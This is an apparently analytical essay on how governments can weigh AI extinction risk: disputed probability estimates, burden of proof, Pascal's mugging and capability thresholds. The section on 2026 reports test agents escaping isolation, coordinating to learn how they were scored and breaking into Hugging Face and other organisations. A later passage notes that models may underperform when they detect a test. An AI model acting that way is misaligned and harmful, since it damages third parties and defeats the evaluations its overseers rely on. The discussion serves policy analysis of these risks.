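Defenders of expected-value calculations can answer that extinction would violate rights too. A company that puts eight billion people at risk without their consent threatens their right to life, so respect for rights is no reason to look only at present harms. This is a good answer, but it has to allow for small risks. Every driver puts strangers in slight danger, and few people think all driving violates those strangers' rights. A theory of rights therefore has to say how much risk is too much, which means it must also consider probabilities.

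They can also point out that most of the conflict is about spending. Rights forbid a government to jail an innocent man, but they do not determine how it should divide a research budget. A ministry that funds work on loss of control instead of a study of biased hiring has not itself discriminated against anyone. The objection is stronger when the state runs the faulty system or has promised to protect people from it. Enforcing a legal right to equal treatment also costs money, because the right is worth little without inspectors and courts.

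Some philosophers accept a compromise in which rights hold until the stakes become enormous. Most people would let the police break into an innocent person's house to stop a bomb that would destroy a city. The compromise works fairly well when only people alive today are counted, because few policies prevent a near-certain massacre by violating one person's rights. It fails quickly with Bostrom's numbers. If reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 100 million lives, someone can claim that nearly any surveillance or detention reduces the risk by that much, and nobody could check the claim. This is a better reason to keep such numbers out of government than the unpopularity of high taxes. Bostrom cautions that his rule is not absolute, but the caution helps only if officials remember it when they are frightened.

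A government can respect rights and still use expected losses to decide part of its work. The director with 50 inspectors could guarantee that everyone who wrongly loses benefits gets a hearing and their money back, however large the expected loss from escaping agents. If that takes 30 inspectors, the director would divide only the other 20 by comparing expected losses. The director still has to choose how many inspectors to assign to this work, because the guarantee could be met on paper whether claimants wait two weeks or two years for a hearing.

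## Disputed probabilities and the burden of proof

The director needs two probabilities to allocate the other 20 inspectors according to expected loss. The office can use its own files to work out the chance that a claimant wrongly loses benefits, but nobody has files that show the chance that an escaped agent, or a more capable successor, starts a catastrophe.

Past harm from AI is a poor basis for estimating the risk of extinction. As the blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, extrapolating from the deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction. But that estimate would be based on today's systems, and the warnings are about systems nobody has built yet.

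### Three ways to arrive at a number

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, think governments should not base policy on estimates of extinction risk. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they accept such forecasts as an academic exercise but argue that a government owes people reasons when it restricts what they may do. They know of only three ways to justify a probability.

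Researchers can estimate a probability by counting similar cases, as car insurers do. An insurer that used a different set of past accidents might change its estimate by 20 per cent, which it can tolerate. For extinction by AI, researchers have tried comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. None of these shows whether anyone can build a superintelligence, or would lose control of it.

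Forecasters can also reason from a theory. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that ended a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how frequency falls as size increases. They can also use physics to estimate roughly how large an impact would have to be to raise enough dust to ruin the world's harvests. Forecasters of AI have no such theory. Some estimate when computers will match the human brain's computing power, but even a correct date would not show whether people could control the resulting AI.

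That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". The most careful exercise they know of is a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, in which participants spent months trying to persuade one another. The tournament produced these estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100.

| | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
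|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Forecasting specialists | close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

The gap between the two medians is worth about $89 trillion, or roughly three years of American GDP, at the $34 trillion per percentage point used earlier for American lives. Few participants changed their minds, although the organisers paid them for persuading others.

Later estimates have hardly converged. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC in December 2024 that he saw a 10 to 20 per cent chance of extinction within 30 years. In September 2025 Dario Amodei gave a 25 per cent chance that things would go "really, really badly", which may include outcomes short of extinction. The leaders of MIRI would give much higher estimates, and Yann LeCun a much lower one.

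Some of this spread arises because the question doesn't specify what people will do about the risk. A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay points out that one can ask how likely an asteroid is to hit if nobody acts, but there is no such baseline for AI. If people do nothing, they build no AI, and companies that do build it try to keep it under control because customers want products that work. Two experts who agree about the technology might answer 2 and 20 per cent because only one of them expects governments to step in. A legislator needs to know how much a particular law would lower the risk, and can't learn that from either estimate.

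### What a track record can prove

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even an excellent record of forecasting elections and wars gives a government little evidence of a forecaster's skill with very rare events. They imagine a forecaster, F, who always knows the true probability, and another, G, who also knows it but never gives a forecast below 1 per cent. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent, F would need to make about a hundred million forecasts before F's better score became apparent under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

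These figures are large mainly because F and G forecast different events, so luck outweighs the small difference between them. If both answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 questions would be enough under the first rule, and only about a thousand of those would concern events with a chance below 1 per cent. Gross exaggeration is even easier to detect. If somebody correctly gives a 1 per cent chance to each of 300 unrelated events, the chance that none of them happens is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor have a stronger argument when they doubt that even proven skill at forecasting coups carries over to AI.

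They also suspect the estimates are too high. People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to study it, and people who fear it are more likely to join the groups that make these forecasts. They find the reasons for underestimation less persuasive, and set them aside on the grounds that people who want restrictions should carry the burden of evidence. That is a little convenient, because some people have a motive to give a low number, such as an engineer whose savings are in an AI company's shares.

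*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends probabilities because they let outsiders check who has been right about AI's progress. This works for forecasts that can be checked within a few years, which Narayanan and Kapoor also favour, but if a forecast of extinction came true, nobody would be left to check it.

### What the experts disagree about

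Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down the arguments about AI that guests made on Lex Fridman's podcast between 2018 and March 2026. They compared the arguments for optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about existential risk, looking for premises that could not both be true. Of the basic disagreements, 40.1 per cent were about cause and effect, 25.7 per cent about forecasts, 19.0 per cent about present facts and 11.1 per cent about values.

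LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether capable systems will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a failure. Evidence could in principle settle these questions, although no one could repeat an experiment that caused extinction.

The podcast guests are not a representative sample of any particular group, and language models did most of the sorting. The guests also mainly discussed how dangerous AI is. Values probably matter more when people discuss how much freedom or income to give up for safety, which is what Cremer and Kemp were worried about.

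### A low bar for a vast loss

When nobody can reliably estimate the probability of a disaster, one side has to bear the burden of proof. The philosopher Huw Price (2024) argues in *Big bang, low bar* that it should be the people who dismiss the danger. The worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Emergency departments follow this rule when they examine many healthy people with chest pain, because missing one heart attack is worse than an unnecessary examination.

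Price's main example is the space shuttle Challenger. In January 1986, engineers at the company that supplied its booster rockets warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals fail. NASA officials were appalled by the idea of a delay, the company's managers overruled their engineers, and seven astronauts died. NASA's management said it had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers put the real risk at about 1 in 100.

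For AI, Price suggests a comparison with commercial flying, which has about one serious accident per 10 million flights. He would treat that rate as a very crude upper limit on an acceptable risk to the species. The units don't match, since a flight lasts a few hours and AI is a whole technology, but the limit is less demanding than it looks, because a one in 10 million chance of killing eight billion people means 800 deaths on average, about as many people as two full jumbo jets carry.

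Critics must therefore show that the danger is negligible, not merely unproven. Somebody who is 99 per cent sure that AI won't cause extinction still concedes a 1 per cent risk, which is 100,000 times Price's limit. Price objects that the editors of Nature, who called the warnings fearmongering, could not have had the expertise to be certain enough that the warnings were wrong. He does not claim to know that they are right.

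Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on the other side because they are concerned with coercion. In their view, a liberal state should not limit freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. An analogy in Price's own discussion supports their position. Criminal courts place the burden of proof on the prosecution because jailing an innocent person is so bad.

The two positions are closer than they sound, because it takes less evidence to justify investigating a risk than to justify a ban. Price is right that a vague but serious warning is enough reason to fund research and inspect a laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor have a good case that it is not enough for a permanent ban. Most proposals fall between these measures, as does the rule that drug makers must show a medicine is safe before they sell it. Many reasonable people think that rule is too strict, but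 few regard it as an abuse of power.

### Keeping imaginary disasters out

Price's rule has an awkward consequence. A stranger demands your wallet and says he will use magical powers to kill a trillion people if you refuse. He is almost certainly lying, but if you think there is one chance in a billion that he isn't, refusing leads to a thousand deaths on average. If you think the chance is smaller, he can threaten to kill more people. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a tiny chance of eternal damnation is reason enough to believe in God.

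Price answers that one should rely on the expertise of whoever raises the alarm, and that the claimed probabilities for AI are far from tiny. But Narayanan and Kapoor distrust those probabilities. If a survey's 5 per cent is only a feeling, it cannot prove that the true risk exceeds one in a billion. Price would do better to say that not knowing a probability is different from knowing that it is tiny, just as nobody who finds a pistol assumes it is unloaded because there are no statistics on it.

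Other tests can rule out the mugger's argument. One is to count only people now alive, which limits the loss to eight billion lives, so he cannot strengthen his case by inventing more victims. Another is to ask for a mechanism with steps that other people can check. A government can test a warning that AI agents will evade their developers' controls by studying existing agents, but it has nothing to examine when someone warns of an alien invasion next year.

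The precaution might also cause a catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that restricting advanced AI to a few companies would leave everybody dependent on the same few models, so that one flaw could be exploited everywhere, and would deprive defenders of tools against cyberattacks and pandemics. They conclude that such restrictions would probably increase existential risk. They have no reference class for that forecast either, but it meets Price's low bar for being taken seriously. His rule is therefore a reason to examine both dangers closely, and does not by itself favour a ban.

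Very low estimates need scrutiny too. Suppose a panel puts the risk at one in a billion, but there is one chance in a thousand that its analysis is badly wrong and the real risk is 1 per cent. The overall risk is then about one in 100,000, ten thousand times the panel's estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor quote Bostrom making this point in general terms and reply, fairly, that no model can be used to calculate the probability that it is itself mistaken.

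### What 81 papers take for granted

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) were disappointed by the rigour of peer-reviewed research on AI risk, which governments might hope is more rigorous than podcasts and surveys. On 27 September 2024 they searched two large databases, Scopus and Web of Science, for English-language articles on AI and existential or catastrophic risk, human extinction, or uncontrollable or "rogue" AI. They found 233 entries, 45 of them duplicates. They kept 110 articles after reading the abstracts and 81 after closer reading. At least two of the three researchers read each of the 81.

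Many of the articles describe AI as a competitor that must beat humans at games or tests, and many link the loss of control to machine consciousness or sentience without showing how a machine would acquire either. Calculations of when disaster will strike, or how likely it is, are very common. One article argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Another suggests that systems built around language models could reduce the chance of an existential catastrophe to about 0.05 per cent. Bareis and colleagues think such figures make an author look like an "expert" to readers and imply that action is needed.

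Almost none of the articles discuss the chips, electricity, investors and governments on which AI depends. Bareis and colleagues advise researchers and officials to focus less on the worst imaginable outcome and more on how AI is embedded in society. They offer questions to ask about any forecast, such as who owns the infrastructure, whether the writer assumes exponential growth, and who gains from the attention.

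These are useful questions, and the missing economics is a serious gap, because a runaway system would need somebody's data centre. But the review gives few counts, so it is hard to tell how many articles "many" means. Its search would also have missed technical work on deceptive or disobedient models that did not use its search terms. Bareis and colleagues conclude that these futures are speculative "wishful worries" rather than plausible trajectories, which goes further than their evidence. Poor arguments for a danger do not show that it is small, and the best arguments matter most to a government, wherever they appeared.

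### What the agents did in 2026

Their search also predated the most relevant evidence, as did a bolder dismissal, *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025), dated 30 November. The paper compared the case for extinction with the record of 2023 to 2025. That case required sustained self-improvement by AI, autonomous strategic awareness, and lethal misalignment (a system acting against the intentions of its developer or user) that nobody could fix. El Louadi found that none of these had been observed in 60 years.

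Less than eight months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. They were taking a test of cyber skills, so some kind of attack was to be expected, but not one on a real company. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 joined the attack. METR thought these agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

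The attack took place on 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th. OpenAI concluded only on the 20th that its own agents were probably responsible. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic's models had also broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, and that one model's malicious software package ran on 15 systems.

This makes some loss of control a present harm to real victims. It also weakens El Louadi's second claim. He does not define strategic awareness precisely, and might say that these agents lacked it, but hundreds of programs that pool information on how they are being judged come close to having it. The break-ins are not evidence for or against self-improvement. El Louadi's evidence on that point includes a fall in yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. Scores cannot exceed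 100 per cent, so gains must shrink as models approach full marks, whether or not progress is slowing.

The incidents do not demonstrate a path to extinction. To cause extinction, an AI system would have to keep control of computers while people tried to remove it, acquire money or physical means, and continue after its task had ended. Breaking into a company's servers is an early step on some possible paths, but most of the later steps remain conjecture.

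The break-ins can leave experts as far apart as before, because how much the news should change someone's estimate depends on what that person already believed. Suppose two people think break-ins like these are five times as likely if advanced AI will prove uncontrollable as they are if it won't. The one who previously gave uncontrollable AI a 1 per cent chance should now give it about 5 per cent, and the one who gave it 50 per cent should now give it about 83 per cent. Someone who blames careless engineers, and thinks the break-ins equally likely either way, should not change their estimate.

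The events of summer 2026 support some of Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments and count against others. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight Institute, they imagine a robot that is told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible and ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips. They argue that its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they trusted it with anything important. In 2026, however, the harm happened during the tests that were supposed to catch such behaviour. Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that the main defences should lie outside the model and that defenders need capable AI. Hugging Face's use of an open model against the agents fits that well. The misconfigured tests also support Bareis and colleagues' advice to examine the organisation around a system as well as the system itself.

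Records of such incidents could in time become the missing reference class, at least for smaller losses of control, if they are fairly complete. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that developers may not have to report similar events unless regulators interpret the Act in light of its purpose. It mentions two more incidents that came to light later, one in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a code-sharing service, and a breach of an Australian government health portal in June.

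### Rules that need no agreed number

Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that help whether the danger is large or negligible. They call their approach resilience, meaning the capacity to absorb a shock and recover. Such policies include early-warning systems, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government and better security for likely targets, all of which would be worth having even if no AI ever escaped human control.

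Narayanan and Kapoor also favour open models and several competing regulators, and admit that both could make a superintelligence harder to control. Their argument now needs a probability, because only people who think superintelligence is unlikely or far off will accept that trade-off. They do think so, partly because they expect AI to spread slowly. *AI is not normal technology* objects that effects that are gradual at first may not stay gradual. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend pursuing both measures cautiously and being ready to change course.

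*Radical Optionality* starts from the more dramatic premise that there is a real possibility AI will, within ten years, transform the world as much as farming or industry did. It still favours much of the same preparation, because governments will need years to build the capacity to oversee such systems and so must start before the systems exist.

A capability threshold goes further than preparation. Legislators decide in advance what a laboratory result will require, without having to settle how likely extinction is. For example, a law could require a developer to guard a model's weights and limit access to it if novices using the model complete the steps for making a pathogen twice as often as novices with only a search engine. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1 per cent and someone who puts it at 20 per cent could both vote for that law. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework similarly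 requires safeguards before release at one level of capability and during development at a higher one. The EU's threshold for systemic risk is easier to measure, but it is based on the size of the training run, not on what the model can do.

Legislators who disagree about the probability of extinction will also disagree about where to set the threshold. Those who fear extinction will want a low threshold, which would cover many harmless models. Tests can also miss an ability because the testers prompt the model poorly or because the model performs worse when it detects a test. A company that tests its own models has a strong incentive to find them just below the threshold. After July 2026, a threshold that applies only once testing is finished plainly comes too late for some systems, so the law needs rules on isolating a model before anyone tests how well it can attack.

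In 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor argued against "extraordinary government intervention", according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). The blogger Stephen Downes, who doesn't really agree with them, lists three features of such an intervention: it restricts people because of anticipated harm, it burdens some who are not directly responsible, and it bypasses the normal processes of government. A ban on all open models would have at least the first two. A threshold that a legislature has debated and published would have the first, since it applies before anyone is hurt, but not the second, since it would burden the developer whose own model crossed it.

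Such a law could also divide the burden of proof between the developer and the government. If a test is inconclusive, the law could require the developer to treat the model as dangerous for a few months, as Price's rule suggests. The government would then have to produce its own evidence to extend the restriction. Without such a limit, the developer would have to prove that no catastrophe was possible, which no test can do.
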